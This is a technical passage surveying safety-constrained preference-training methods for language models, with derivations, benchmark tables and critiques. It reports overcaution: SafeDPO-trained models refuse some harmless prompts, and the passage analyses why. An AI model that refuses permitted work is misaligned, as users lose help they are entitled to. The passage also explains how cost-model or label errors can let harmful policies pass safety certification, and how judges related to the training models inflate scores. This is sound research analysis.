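Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the ban. They set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity, which turns the usual formula for the optimum into

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe},\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}.\end{cases}$$

This requires the reference policy to give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. This assumption is mild because a refusal counts as safe.

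Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward of minus infinity loses every comparison with a safe one. A developer can therefore impose the ban by editing the data:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs then has the banned policy as its optimum. SafeDPO also subtracts a margin Δ from the winner's lead in implicit reward whenever the loser is unsafe. The paper proves that this leaves the optimum unchanged, because the lead is already infinite at the optimum. The proof assumes an unrestricted policy. In a real network the margin affects the result, and helpfulness got worse at Δ = 50.

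The third rule also leaves a gap when each prompt has only one pair of responses. If both are unsafe, they drop out of the data, and the loss no longer limits their probability. With unlimited data, each would sometimes be paired with a safe response and so stay in the data.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs with safety labels. A separate cost model rated 97.2% of SafeDPO's responses harmless, compared with 38.6% for DPO on the helpfulness labels. Removing the pairs with an unsafe winner, without swapping any, brought the harmless rate to only 50.5%. Human annotators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's. With 200 responses per method, that difference could easily be due to chance.

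The price of the ban appears on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, some worded to look dangerous:

| Method | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found the same trade-off across a range of model families. Of the methods they trained, DPO and SafeDPO produced the least harmful responses, but the resulting models refused harmless requests more often, wrote worse answers, and became less likely to produce the preferred responses. Cherednichenko and Klypa were promoting a rival method, but their finding about refusals agrees with the results reported for SafeDPO in its original paper.

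### Bregman Safety Optimization: a finite penalty

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, replace minus infinity with a finite penalty. Let $s(x,y)$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let the reward be $r-C\,s$ for some $C>0$. The optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-Cs)/\beta}$, so its odds follow the earlier formula for the RLHF optimum, with an extra factor for safety. Write $O_\pi$ for the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ under a policy π, and let $p$ be the probability that people find $y_w$ more helpful. Then

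$$O_{\pi^*}=O_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{C}{\beta}\,(s_w-s_l)\Big).$$

The factors are the reference policy's odds, people's preference and the correction for safety.

Bregman Preference Optimization, described earlier, fits a model ratio to the odds against the recorded winner. The safety method keeps those odds and puts the correction into the model ratio:

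$$R_\theta=\exp\!\big(-\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)+C(s_w-s_l)\big]\big).$$

The loss on a record keeps its earlier form, with a free choice of the strictly convex function $f$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the penalised optimum minimises every such loss, if the policy is unrestricted and every pair can occur. The logistic choice of $f$ gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)+C(s_w-s_l)\big),$$

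which is SafeDPO's loss with a margin of $C$. This gives a derivation for the margin, which the SafeDPO paper adds as a practical aid.

The two losses have the same formula but apply to different data. In the example above, people choose the unsafe response in 73% of the original records. With $C=5$, the loss on those records is lowest when the safe response leads by 4, as the penalty requires. SafeDPO first swaps the labels where needed, so that the safe response is marked as preferred in every record. The loss then keeps falling as the safe response's lead grows, so the margin no longer determines the target.

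In practice, Bregman Safety Optimization also swaps and drops pairs, because $e^{C}$ makes the gradients unstable when $C$ is large. Nguyen and colleagues correctly argue that a large penalty reverses the preference anyway, but a finite penalty makes the safe response win most of the time, not every time as the swap does. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the loss they trained with. For the $f$ they recommend, the loss on a swapped pair has no lower bound.

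A penalty of 30 worked best among those tested, which ranged from 5 to 50, but it is large. If the code follows the printed formulas, a swapped pair starts with $R_\theta=e^{30}$ and a gradient weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe responses. Clipping the gradient would keep the update finite, but the model would then learn almost nothing from the other pairs in any batch that contains a swapped pair.

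Nguyen and colleagues' plots for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B still show the method ahead of Safe RLHF and SafeDPO in both helpfulness and the share of harmless responses. On the smaller model, however, harmlessness fell at penalties of 40 and above. Both scores collapsed when the parameter that makes the gradient weight grow with $R_\theta$ increased from 0.2, its best value, to 0.6 or 1.

### The harm that remains at a finite penalty

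With a penalty of 5 and β = 1, the odds of the unsafe response in the example are $(0.3/0.7)\times e^{1-5}\approx 0.0079$. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore give that response about 0.8% of the time, or nearly 8,000 times in a million such requests.

The remaining probability of an unsafe response depends on the penalty divided by β. At β = 0.1, the same penalty leaves a probability of about $2\times10^{-18}$. The probability also depends on the prompt. If a cleverly worded request makes the reference policy answer unsafely 99% of the time, the optimal policy with β = 1 and a penalty of 5 still does so 64% of the time.

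Kim and colleagues derive how large the penalty must be. If rewards span a range of $R$ and the reference policy gives safe responses a probability of at least $q$, the unsafe probability is at most ε whenever

$$C\ge R+\beta\log\frac{1-q}{q}+\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

Limiting unsafe responses to one in a million requires a penalty of 14.0 for the ordinary prompt and 19.4 for the cleverly worded one. To use this formula, a developer has to know $q$ for the worst prompt anyone will send.

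The cost model rated 2.8% of SafeDPO's responses harmful. At its optimum, SafeDPO bans harmful responses rather than applying a finite penalty, so these must come from imperfect training, responses outside the data, or errors by the cost model or the annotators.

### A first policy in place of the reward model

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, return to the average limit. They call the problem constrained preference optimization, a name Yang and colleagues also use for an unrelated ranking method. Their data contain separate comparisons of which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. None of the comparisons are based on $r-\lambda c$, so the DPO derivation doesn't apply directly.

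Their solution is to train two policies. At a given λ, the best policy π satisfies $r-\lambda c=h_\pi$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the cost is $(r-h_\pi)/\lambda$ plus a constant. The reward is unknown, but ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons gives a first policy $\pi_r$, whose implicit reward can stand in for it. If $y_+$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one, the loss for the second policy is

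$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_+\mid x)}{\pi(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_-\mid x)}{\pi(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The original reference policy cancels out. For a fixed λ, the loss is the DPO loss on the harm comparisons, with the first policy as the reference and β/λ as the penalty strength. Wachi and colleagues also used the first policy as a reference in 2024, but they needed to know the right λ in advance. Wei and colleagues add a way to find λ and an error analysis. They prove that for each λ their loss has the same solutions as Safe RLHF with fitted reward and cost models.

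Comparisons alone are not enough to find λ. Whether the average cost is above zero depends on the cost's absolute level, which comparisons leave undetermined, as they do for a reward. Wei and colleagues therefore use yes-or-no safety labels on the reference policy's responses, and assume that a response with cost $c$ is labeled "harmful" with probability σ(c). A response with zero cost would then be labeled harmful half the time. The algorithm reweights these labels by the density ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to estimate the current policy's average cost, adjusts λ, and trains again. After $K$ rounds it returns an equal mixture of all $K$ policies, which can meet the average limit even if some of the individual policies don't.

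The theorem assumes that some policy has an average cost strictly below zero, and that the developer knows a number ρ large enough to cap the search for λ. If λ starts at ρ and may fall no lower than $\lambda_{\min}$, then up to constants

$$\text{loss in the RLHF objective}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\rho\,C_{\max}}{\sqrt K}+\lambda_{\min}C_{\max}+B,\qquad\text{average cost}\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_{\max}}{\sqrt K}+\frac{B}{\rho},$$

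where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost and $B$ collects the errors from finite data. The second bound allows the policy to break the limit by a small amount, which shrinks as the data and the number of rounds grow.

For text, $B$ is too large to be useful. It grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, and with the largest density ratio between a trained policy and the reference. The general upper bound on that ratio is $e^{60}$ when rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, ρ = 1 and β = 0.1.

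An online version removes the dependence on coverage by collecting new comparisons in every round. It adds a bonus for poorly covered responses, treating them as more helpful and less harmful than estimated from the data, so that the policy tries them and annotators judge them. This is the opposite of pessimism, so training produces responses of unknown safety by design. Wei and colleagues tested it only in a simulation with 30 prompts and ten responses, where it found good, safe responses missing from the fixed data.

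Identity preference optimisation also avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption. Win rates against the reference policy replace the reward and the cost, and the limit becomes a cap on how often people judge the policy's response more harmful than one from the reference. Similar bounds hold, but the limit is now relative to the reference policy. The reference scores 50% against itself, so a cap of 45% only requires the policy to be somewhat less harmful than the reference, however harmful the reference is.

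On Llama 3 8B, these were the average scores from the public reward and cost models of the Safe RLHF project, with higher numbers better in both columns:

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.9 | −5.3 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| Primal-dual DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Primal-dual DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 |
| Primal-dual identity preference optimisation, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 |

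These runs kept λ fixed, so they show the trade-off but do not test a limit. Another version adjusted λ, using 1,024 labelled responses. The method in the last row also had more information, because its training used win rates estimated from repeated comparisons.

### Testing the policy that training produced

Some machine-learning algorithms offer a different kind of guarantee by returning a solution only after it passes a statistical test. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls them Seldonian and describes early versions for digital marketing, which guaranteed a minimum level of performance with a probability the user chose.

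Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the idea to Safe RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train a policy on the rest, under a stricter cost limit than the real one so that it is likely to pass. The policy then answers the $m$ held-out prompts, and a cost model scores its answers. If the scores have mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\hat s$, the policy passes when

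$$\bar c+t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat s}{\sqrt m}\le 0,$$

where $t_{1-\delta}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. With a mean of −0.1, a standard deviation of 3 and δ = 0.1, a policy passes on 4,000 prompts but fails on 400.

With probability at most δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose true average score is above the limit. The proof assumes that the prompts are independent and that the sample mean is close to normal, which is reasonable for large samples. It does not assume realizability, coverage, the Bradley–Terry model or successful training, which are the assumptions that weaken the theorems above.

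In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, every policy passed the test and none was unsafe on a larger held-out set. This fits the theorem, since a true failure rate of 10% would produce no failures in 30 trials only 4% of the time. But because no policy was unsafe, the trials don't show whether the test would reject one that was. In single runs with stricter limits, the new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

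The certificate covers only the average of the cost model's scores on prompts like those in the test. Because it covers an average, safety compensation remains possible. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may also rephrase requests to evade detection. They don't discuss a problem with the scores themselves. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's loss that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms and fit only comparisons, so the loss doesn't fix where zero lies. A cost model with 5 added to every score would fit the data equally well and could make the same policy fail the test.

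The test doesn't require a cost model. A developer could train a policy with SafeDPO, have people label its responses to held-out prompts, and bound the share of unsafe ones. If none of 3,000 responses is unsafe, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. SafeDPO's perfect score on the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts supports only a limit of about 1.5%, even if those prompts are treated as a random sample. No finite sample can certify that a policy never gives unsafe responses. The test also becomes unreliable if a developer keeps trying new policies on the same held-out prompts until one passes. If each test has up to a 10% chance of passing an unsafe policy (δ = 0.1), the chance that at least one of ten independent unsafe candidates passes could be as high as 65%.

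### When the safety labels are wrong

Label errors change the optimum that the theorems describe. If annotators fail to flag the example's unsafe response in 10% of records, those records keep their original winner, which is usually the unsafe response. With β = 1, no margin and unlimited data, SafeDPO's optimum then produces the unsafe response 3.3% of the time instead of never. A margin of 10 reduces this to about two in a million, so the margin affects the optimum when labels are imperfect.

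False alarms have the opposite effect, and the margin amplifies it. If people find a harmless answer exactly as helpful as a refusal, but annotators wrongly call it unsafe 10% of the time, then at β = 0.1 SafeDPO multiplies the odds of refusing by about 7 without a margin and by about 90 with a margin of 10. This may partly explain why SafeDPO refuses so many harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues attribute those refusals to the ban itself.

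In the primal-dual method, random labeling errors can hide rare but severe harm. Suppose 90% of a policy's responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 10, so the average is 0.1 and the policy breaks the limit. If a tenth of the labels are reversed at random, no response can appear to cost more than 2.2, and the estimated average falls to −0.48, so the algorithm would lower λ.

A certificate is easier to correct, provided the error rate is known. If annotators miss 20% of unsafe responses and raise no false alarms, a certified limit of 1% corresponds to a true limit of 1.25%. Systematic errors are more serious because if a cost model misses a whole category of harm, a policy that produces that harm can still be certified. Testing on more prompts then increases confidence in the certificate without correcting the error.

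Training makes such errors more likely to matter when the same cost model is used to train the policy and then to test it, as in Chittepu and colleagues' method. This can greatly distort scores. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3 when the judges were models closely related to those Safe RLHF had trained against, but independent judges found no such gap.
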